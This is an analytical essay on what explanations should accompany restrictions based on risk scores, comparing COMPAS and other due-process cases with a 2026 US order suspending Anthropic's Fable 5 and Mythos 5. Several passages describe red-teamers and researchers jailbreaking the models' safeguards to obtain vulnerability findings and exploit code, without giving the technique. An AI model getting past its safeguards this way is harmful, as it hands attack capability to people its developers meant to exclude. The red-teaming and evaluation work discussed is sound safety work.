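# What an Evaluation Report Must Explain Before It Can Justify Restricting an AI Model

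## Scores, evaluation results and the restrictions that rest on them

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person or system is to cause a stated harm. American courts and prisons use risk scores to set bail, choose sentences and decide on parole. Nearly every US state has adopted them in some form, according to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal. AI developers and governments use something similar, the evaluation result, which is the outcome of a test of an AI model, such as the share of hacking tasks it completed or the share of attacks its safeguards stopped. Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training and filters, that keep a deployed model from giving harmful help. Either a risk score or an evaluation result can become the basis for a restriction, which is any measure that limits a person's liberty or benefits,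 or that blocks, delays, narrows or withdraws a model's deployment.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge refused probation to Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. One of the judge's reasons was a high score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker, Northpointe, keeps the calculation secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the safeguards, though it also said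 the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In both disputes, officials acted on a general finding against a particular person or model, and it is unclear what reasons they owed, or whether a score without reasons can support such a decision at all.

### How a recidivism score is made

Recidivism means a return to crime, but most tools measure rearrest. A developer starts with records of past offenders, which include facts such as age and number of earlier arrests, and whether police arrested each person again, typically within two years. A statistical procedure then finds a multiplier, or weight, for each fact so that the weighted facts best predict rearrest. Many crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests follow no crime, so, as The Appeal points out, the result depends on how police behave as well as how the scored person behaves.

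To score someone new, an official collects answers from the criminal file and, for COMPAS, from an interview. Northpointe sets out the next steps in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The scale for violent recidivism has five inputs, and the software multiplies each by its weight and adds them up:

raw score = −w₁ × (current age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (problems with work and education) + w₅ × (history of breaking supervision rules)

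The minus signs mean that risk falls as people get older. Northpointe prints the equation without the values of the weights.

Raw scores on this scale run from about −4 to about 2 and would mean nothing to a judge, so the software compares each one with a norm group, a sample of offenders whom Northpointe has already scored. Northpointe ranked the 7,381 people in the composite norm group and divided them into ten roughly equal groups, or deciles. A raw score above −1.20 is higher than about 70% of that group's scores and falls in decile 8, 9 or 10. Deciles 1 to 4 are classed as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reader appears to receive a page of bars on a ten-point scale, judging from a sample of Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*.

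The guide describes a hypothetical man of 51 who was first arrested at 33. His arrests for assault, domestic violence and a weapons offence put him in the top decile for history of violence, but his predicted risk of violence is only in decile 3 because his age lowers the score so much. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, his predicted risk would be in decile 8. Someone who saw only the bar would not know that these two ages had moved him from low to high risk.

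A decile also depends on the norm group, which the agency chooses. If that group consists of very violent people, someone quite dangerous can get a low decile. Wisconsin's corrections department had used the composite norm group for both prisoners and people under supervision in the community. In a draft *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, its staff set out to pick a better one using 3,546 and 17,593 local assessments. The cutoffs between risk bands are also choices. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism* classifies a man with a general score of 45 as high risk and a woman with the same score as medium risk.

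### How an AI evaluation result is made

An evaluator first fixes the version of the model and its settings, because the same model can behave differently under different standing instructions or with more randomness in its answers. The evaluator then chooses a set of tasks and decides how many attempts to allow. One try per question imitates an ordinary user, while hundreds of rewordings imitate someone determined to get a forbidden answer. A program, a person or a second language model then marks the answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends that evaluators report these choices, among other details.

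The raw outcome is usually a success rate. The Canadian post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model might do better or worse on a different set of similar questions, and the 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this chance variation, runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better. With 1,000 questions, the interval for the same success rate would be roughly 81% to 85%. Adding questions does not help, however, if the tasks do not resemble what users will do.

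Tests of safeguards are scored the same way, with blocked attacks in place of right answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that a new filter blocked the technique behind the June order in "over 99% of cases", but does not give the number of cases. Blocking 99 of 100 attempts gives the same rate as blocking 9,900 of 10,000, but the smaller test has a much larger margin of error. The figure also covers only one technique, so it does not show how well the filter blocks others.

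Recidivism scores and AI evaluation results differ in how they can support a judgement about risk. Developers of recidivism scores can validate them by testing whether they predict what they are meant to predict in the population where they are used. Northpointe cites, among others, a study of 25,347 people in a Michigan prisoner re-entry programme. A new AI model has no comparable record of releases with known harms, so the evaluator, or the official who reads the evaluation report, has to argue from the test result to the risk of harm. Much of that argument concerns marginal capability, which is what the model lets a user do that other available tools do not. Anthropic has proposed grading a jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards) by how far beyond existing tools it takes the user, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily others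 could find the technique. Anthropic has an obvious stake in how jailbreaks are graded, and it says that the industry has no agreed standard.

### Four meanings of "explanation"

A defendant or a developer who asks for an explanation may want an answer to any of these questions:

1. How does the instrument work in general?
2. Why did this case get this result?
3. Why does the result indicate danger?
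4. Why does the danger warrant this restriction?

An explanation of the instrument covers the inputs, weights and comparison group behind a score, or the task set and marking behind an evaluation result. Some developers give this explanation in full. The Public Safety Assessment is a widely used bail tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an organisation that publishes material on it, lists its nine factors and describes how the points for each add up to scores from 1 to 6. A defendant with the points table and his own record could recalculate his scores.

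An explanation of the result shows how the instrument was applied in one case. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* describes John Walls, a Kansas defendant who asked to see his assessment and got a cover page with summary scores. The court refused him the questions, the answers and the points for each, then sentenced him to a highly supervised form of probation. An appeals court threw the sentence out because he could not challenge the accuracy of the information without those details. This kind of explanation is the most practical of the four. If a clerk types 12 arrests instead of 2, the defendant is the person most likely to notice, but only if he sees the form. For an AI model, the equivalent of that form is the record of what the testers typed and what the model produced.

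Explaining the danger means saying what specific harm a label refers to and how likely that harm is. The federal pretrial tool sorts people into five levels. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of people at level 5 go on to face a new charge, though a judge might well suppose that the level means an 80% to 100% chance of trouble. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic did not deny that the model had found software flaws, but argued that this was not dangerous because weaker models could find the same ones.

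Even a perfectly accurate forecast of missed court hearings doesn't settle which restriction, if any, to impose. Many people who miss a court date are homeless, have no childcare, or forgot, and a text message might address the same risk that a judge would otherwise use jail to prevent. Anthropic also made this type of objection when it argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users.

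In practice, a score can come with one of these explanations but not another. A validation study can show that people with high scores reoffend more often, which partly explains the danger, even if the developer keeps the weights secret. Much of the disagreement between courts and critics is about whether that is enough.

### Secrecy and complexity

An opaque score is one whose inputs, weights or method the affected party cannot examine. Sometimes the cause is secrecy. The COMPAS violence scale is a sum of five terms, which anyone could check with a calculator if Northpointe released the weights, but the company treats the weights as a trade secret. Evaluators of AI models have other reasons for secrecy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises them not to make working jailbreaks public and to withhold part of any test set. Published questions end up in the training data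 of later models, which then do well because they have already seen the questions.

Complexity is a different obstacle from secrecy because disclosure doesn't remove it. Some risk tools use machine learning, and their predictions can depend on thousands of interacting weights. A defendant who received every weight would still not know why he scored high. A company can address secrecy by disclosing the weights, even if only to a judge or to an expert under a duty of confidence. Addressing complexity requires either using a simpler model or testing the complicated one from outside to see how it behaves. AI evaluation uses outside testing because nobody can tell from a large language model's parameters what it will do, so evaluators give it tasks and count the results. The test may be simple even though the model is not, but using a second language model to mark the answers brings some of that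 complexity into the measurement.

### Kinds of restriction

For a person, the restriction may be closer supervision, a refusal of probation, detention before trial or a longer time in prison, and outside the criminal courts it may be the loss of a benefit. For an AI model the range runs roughly like this, from mild to severe:

- a delay to the release while testing continues
- release with stricter filters, at some cost to legitimate users
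- release to approved users only
- a bar on some class of users, such as foreign nationals
- withdrawal from everyone

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went through most of the listed restrictions in under three weeks. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the government had sent a letter barring foreign nationals from using the models (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) then reported that Mythos 5 could return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with no change for Fable 5. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a filter that, by Anthropic's account, flags more harmless coding requests than before. The wording of an order is therefore a poor guide to how much access it removes.

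### Due process and the Mathews factors

American law already has a method for deciding how much procedure a restriction requires. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Procedural due process is the part of that guarantee that requires fair proceedings, and what counts as fair depends on the kind of decision.

The standard test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a US Supreme Court case of 1976. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a hearing beforehand. The Court ruled against him, since he could answer in writing before the payments stopped and have a full hearing later, and it named three factors for courts to weigh:

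1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards (procedural ones, in this sense)
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of more procedure

The middle factor allows the demand for explanation to be argued case by case. Showing Walls his answers would have barely burdened Kansas and might have exposed a false entry. It is less certain that a defendant would benefit from seeing the COMPAS weights. He would probably need a statistician to use them, though they might reveal that his youth accounts for most of his score, which a judge could want to know. With an AI model, the private interest is the developer's business and its customers' access. That is less serious than a prison term but affects far more people, and the government may have a real interest in preventing an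 attack method from spreading.

The test has limits here because due process binds governments, not companies withdrawing their own models, and because courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Its factors are still a useful list of what to weigh, but people weigh them very differently. One view is that nobody should be restricted unless the grounds are contestable, meaning stated fully enough for the affected party to check and answer them. Another is that a decision-maker may use an opaque score if its limits are known and other, independent reasons support the decision. A third is that when the possible harm is grave enough, a government may act before proving the danger or disclosing its evidence.

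## The 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public, with filters meant to block access to the hacking ability. Anthropic itself considered the underlying model dangerous in the wrong hands. Fortune reported that when the company first shared a Mythos model with selected companies in April, it warned that wider distribution would be too risky. The dispute in June was over whether Fable 5's filters worked well enough, and what the government had to tell Anthropic before acting on the belief that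 they didn't.

### The Amazon report and the order

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a way past the filters. Anthropic says the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding. Amazon did not confirm the details. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

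The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models for everyone that night. Tom Tugendhat, a British MP, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight.

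### What the letter contained

The Commerce Department did not release the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. The text confirmed Anthropic's complaint about missing details. Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before it exported either model or gave access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as Bloomberg's reporters noted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The requirement would last until the department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

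Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Normally the department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists a controlled technology in a published rule that every exporter must follow. With an "is informed" letter, the bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, and nobody has a chance to comment first. Officials have used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A chipmaker can learn from such a letter which customer worries the government, but Anthropic's letter covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

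Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or a military-intelligence user. The second provision covers a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela.

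Section 744.22(b) requires a factual judgment that the risk exists and is unacceptable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's law firm commentary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), is more sympathetic to the government on this point. It finds a factual basis for the risk in the public record, given press reports about the models' offensive abilities, but no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreign person regardless of country, as the order did.

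Whether the department had the power to issue the order was a separate dispute. Fable 5's users receive answers to their prompts but not the model's weights, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless thought the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because the regulations define technology broadly enough that dangerous answers from a model might count. But he argued that a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were in fact inadequate.

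### The government's case

The fullest public defence of the order came a day later from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and previously the administration's AI czar. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that got past the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Officials then imposed the export control "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also reports his response to the claim that the jailbreak was minor. He argued that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon can hardly be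 minor.

Sacks had a good argument from consistency. He wrote that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a flaw in the only safeguard between that weapon and the public. The argument works if the flaw gives access to the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. If it gives access only to things any model can do, Anthropic can hold both positions without contradiction.

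Sacks's account was also second-hand. He introduced it as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government, and the department declined to comment. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives one part of the account some support, citing a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. The report does not settle whether he refused to repair the model, which is different from refusing to withdraw it.

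In July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler about Jassy's reported call at a hearing of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Kessler is the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Jayapal pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department does that work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He named no test or result in the exchanges that S&P Global reports. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. In his view they didn't have to, because an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from the State,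 Defense and Energy departments.

Some of the best public evidence that Fable 5's filters could fail came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads its red team (the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), posted that his colleagues had needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row using software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

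Davies made the claim under his own name and said how much effort was involved, which is more than any US official did. But the statement, as SiliconANGLE quotes it, includes no success rate or comparison with other models, so a reader can't tell whether the malicious answers went beyond what an attacker could get elsewhere. There is also no evidence that US officials relied on it. SiliconANGLE at first suspected a connection, but Anthropic later attributed the order to Amazon's report.

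The White House may have had another reason for the order. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that it acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and that the company blocks access from inside China. This account rests on an unnamed source, but the suspicion would fit a provision about foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. It would also help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose few approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards.

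### Anthropic's case

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Rozenshtein notes that days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable, and that there should be protection against arbitrary decisions. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts" and complained that it had received only a spoken description of the problem.

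Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. Before launch, the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and the company said none of them had found a universal jailbreak. But every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic argued that if one was enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise thinks that perfect resistance is currently unattainable and that a regime demanding it may be incompatible with having useful models at all.

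Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is compatible with what Davies wrote, since he claimed only progress towards one. Anthropic also said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either benign answers or minor findings, which is harder to reconcile with his word "malicious". The institute may not have shown Anthropic the answers it obtained, or the two may have had different standards for what counts as harmful.

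The most important evidence on Anthropic's side comes from tests it described on 30 June, which checked whether weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and other models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and comparatively weak model. Kimi comes from a Chinese developer, so if Anthropic is right, an American export control could not have kept this level of ability away from China.

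These tests bear directly on marginal capability, but Anthropic ran them itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and its post doesn't give the number of attempts, the success rates or the instructions. "Could identify" could describe a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts or one that finds it every time. How much help the weaker models had also matters, because finding a flaw in a few lines that someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it in a large program.

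A deeper problem is that the tests compare what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's report with what is available elsewhere, while the government feared what else the same technique might produce. Even if that output is easy to get elsewhere, the technique might also expose abilities that aren't. Checking this would require trying the technique on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve and seeing whether the filters stopped it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and it may well have run such a test, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

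### What outsiders could check

Anyone can pay to use GPT-5.5, but repeating Anthropic's comparison also requires the material in Amazon's report, which only a few people had seen. One of them was Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), she wrote on 15 June that the findings didn't involve mass exploitation and that the prompts were of a kind that supports defensive work. Her account is the best independent evidence on how serious the jailbreak was, and it favours Anthropic, though reading a report is not the same as rerunning its tests. On 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The number of signatures is weaker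 evidence than it seems unless the signatories had also seen the findings.

People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", which demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited. Security teams use these to understand what to fix, but an attacker can use the same code as a starting point. Amazon and Moussouris could therefore agree about what the model had produced and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

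Outsiders could not check the conversation in which Amodei supposedly refused to fix the problem, or the risk evaluation that Kessler mentioned. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the office that Kessler pointed to thought highly of the filters that the department had acted against. The two positions are compatible, since even strong filters may leave too much risk when the model behind them is powerful enough. But the public has heard CAISI's opinion through Anthropic and the department's through Kessler, and has not seen the tests behind either.

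### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of trusted partners and to the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. The list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies on it, according to Bove. Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he also mentioned commitments on protocols and standards without elaborating. He did not give permission for Fable 5. The government therefore restored access first to the version with fewer safeguards, which makes sense if it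 cared mainly about who was using the models.

A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reimposing it and provided no notice, hearing or appeal. On X, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

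### The four explanations

John Walls, the Kansas defendant, at least received summary scores, but the letter to Anthropic contained no score. Lutnick would have had to name the test or method behind his judgement to explain the instrument. He would also have had to state what Fable 5 did, and under what conditions, to explain the result. Anthropic pieced together some of this from conversations with officials and from the Amazon report, and was able to dispute it, but had to guess which report to answer.

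The letter goes a little further in explaining the danger, because "military-intelligence end use" names a type of harm. But it explains none of the steps by which a jailbreak that reveals software flaws would benefit a foreign intelligence service. Lutnick also did not say why a worldwide licence requirement was necessary when a better filter might have been enough, or why it had to include Mythos 5. Sacks later said the reason for acting against Fable 5 was that Anthropic had turned down the milder option. That is the right sort of reason, but it came from an adviser on social media the day after the models went offline.

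On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked for most of what was missing. Their letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), contains twelve questions. They asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision and the names of the people who prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. The members offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy alone would not have been a reason to refuse to answer.

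The government explained its decision to lift the order hardly better than its decision to impose it. The three commitments are promises about future conduct, not findings about the model, so they don't show that the danger had passed. Anthropic published more than the government did, including the new filter and its 99% blocking rate, but it had an interest in getting the order lifted. This should trouble the order's supporters as much as its critics, because anyone who believed on 12 June that Fable 5 put a cyberweapon in public hands had little evidence on 1 July that it no longer did, apart from Anthropic's word and a cabinet secretary's assurance.

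Many critics focused on the lack of a general rule. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the government had acted on a third party's claim without published criteria or notice. The libertarian Cato Institute argued that the rule of law requires treating like cases alike, so the department should have been writing to other developers with similar models. Some suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. The suspicion that Anthropic had been singled out weakened somewhat on 26 June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. However, the government made that request before OpenAI's launch, and it had issued an order to Anthropic three days after Anthropic's launch.

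The order had fewer defenders than critics. They included the investor Marc Andreessen, and some critics accused them of having opposed much milder regulation under President Biden. Japan Today reported that other observers thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by warning for years about models like its own. Kessler defended the order on practical grounds, telling the House committee that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. This may get developers to cooperate, but it gives them little idea of what a model has to do to pass.

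### The lawsuit

A customer brought the legal challenge, and Anthropic was not a party to it. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 immediately. In the complaint, quoted in CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion argued that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company can't win back competitive ground lost during a suspension. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

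According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion relied on a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under several statutes. One argument was that giving access to a model over the internet is not an export. Another was that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some kinds of trade restriction.

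*Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* ended without a ruling on whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the letter or needed to give reasons for it. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, days after news that the government had rescinded the order.

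## The view that a restriction needs reasons its target can contest

Legion's case produced no ruling, but other judges have had to decide what reasons a government owes teachers who lose their jobs, or disabled people who lose their support, because of a score. Some have ruled that an opaque score was not enough. Their rulings fit the view that nobody should face a restriction without individualised reasons, which connect a general finding to the particular person or model. On this view, the official has to say what about this case justifies the restriction, in enough detail for the person or company to answer. "Offenders like this one often reoffend" would not count, and neither would "models of this kind can find software flaws".

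### Finding errors

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, made an early version of the argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008), when government agencies were handing decisions about benefits to software. Her examples included systems that made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions about Medicaid, food stamps and welfare. Other systems, used to find parents who owed child support, took money from the wages of people who owed nothing. *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) quotes her complaint that some systems "adjudicate in secret" while others keep no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. An appeal is of little use without that record, because neither the claimant nor the judge can tell whether the software applied the law correctly.

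A person who can see the data behind a risk score may still be unable to show that an error in it affected the score. *Predicting Future Criminals* (Lu, 2025) describes Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole after a mistake in the data behind his COMPAS score. He could point to the mistake but couldn't prove that it had changed the result. On the COMPAS violence scale, for instance, whether a false entry under history of violence moves a man from medium to high risk depends on a secret weight and on how close he already was to the cutoff. Citron makes the same complaint about Eric Loomis's case in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, because Loomis could check his criminal record but not how much it counted.

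From 2011 to 2016, the Houston school district used scores from a program called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results beyond what the pupils' earlier results predicted. Courthouse News reports that the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS Institute, the company behind the software, treated the algorithm as a trade secret, and even the district could not see how SAS had calculated the scores (Education Week, 2017). The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, including Daniel Santos, an award-winning teacher whom the district rated ineffective.

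Under the precedent that applies in Texas, a school district that wants to dismiss a public school teacher must tell her the reasons in enough detail for her to show any mistake in them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, Smith (2017) was the first judge in his circuit to consider that requirement where the reason was a score from a private company's algorithm. He refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural due process claim. The district had admitted that scores could be wrong. It had also told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's score alone, because the company, SAS, would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost more and might change everyone else's results. A teacher's score could therefore be wrong because of bad data about a colleague, which she had no way to inspect.

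Smith rejected a separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for firing anyone. He reasoned that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools even if the results are mediocre. The teachers therefore lost their complaint about accuracy but could still pursue their complaint about secrecy. Validation alone would not have resolved that complaint, because even an excellent study of EVAAS would have shown only that the scores were right on average, and Santos needed to know whether his was right. Smith also saw no need to make SAS publish its method, since a court could strike down the district's policy and leave the company's secret alone.

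The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial, so the case has limited weight as precedent. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national organisation, said the settlement ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. That is one party's account, but if it is right, the demand for contestable reasons led the district to stop using the scores for dismissals, not just to use them better.

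In Idaho the government controlled the formula itself. The state's Medicaid programme pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live in the community instead of an institution. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho explains that an outside assessor gathers information about each person every year, and software turns it into a spending limit. In July 2011 the state changed the formula's variables and weights. The class action complaint, published by ACLU of Idaho (2019), alleges that some budgets fell by as much as 42% and that the health department described its methods as secrets. K.W., for whom the case is named, was 30 and had a functional age of 15 months, so someone else would have to bring any challenge on his behalf.

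The department's 2011 notices gave only the new amount, according to a summary of the appeal by the legal research site Midpage. A notice that Judge B. Lynn Winmill considered in 2014 also mentioned several factors that might have affected the budget. He found it inadequate as well, because it did not specify "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget", as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014). A federal appeals court agreed with him the next year.

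Winmill's 2016 ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* covered more than the wording of notices. ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes his finding that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", in violation of due process. He ordered the department to develop substantial further safeguards, and it agreed in a settlement to build a new system. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has still not introduced a fair replacement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an official who oversees compliance, to speed up the work. The ACLU represented the plaintiffs and may judge the state harshly, but the appointment suggests that the court was also dissatisfied.

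### Likely inferences and explained ones

If errors were the only reason to demand explanations, the demand would weaken as tools became more accurate. In *Plausible Cause*, Brennan-Marquez (2017) asks whether the demand should survive even when a machine is usually right. He imagines a Contraband Detector, which processes more than a hundred variables and displays the address of a home that probably contains illegal weapons. It is right 80% of the time. The police take an address to a judge and ask for a search warrant, with the detector's success rate as their only evidence. Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse, even though the Fourth Amendment's standard for a warrant is probable cause and 80% is surely probable.

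His argument depends on a distinction between probability and plausibility. An inference is probable if it usually turns out to be true when the facts are similar. It is plausible if it would explain the facts, and more plausible the better it explains them compared with the alternatives. The two normally go together, but an inference can be plausible and still improbable. A lanky eighteen-year-old with heart palpitations has some reason to suspect Marfan syndrome, a disorder associated with long, thin limbs, though only two or three people in 10,000 have it. The diagnosis is unlikely, but it would explain both his build and his palpitations, so calling a doctor would be sensible.

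Conversely, the police can have a likely inference without an adequate explanation of the particular case. Suppose that 80% of the homes that use ten times the normal amount of electricity are used to make drugs. A search of one such home would probably succeed. But the occupant might be a keen cook, or run a computer server, or have gone away for months and left the television on. A judge cannot tell from the electricity figure alone which explanation is true of that home.

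Brennan-Marquez argues that people can compare the explanations only if the facts behind the inference are known, traceable and rich enough to suggest more than one explanation. They can't do so if a company conceals its inputs, or if a model's inputs are public but interact in ways nobody can follow. The electricity example has neither problem, but its single fact is too little information for comparing explanations.

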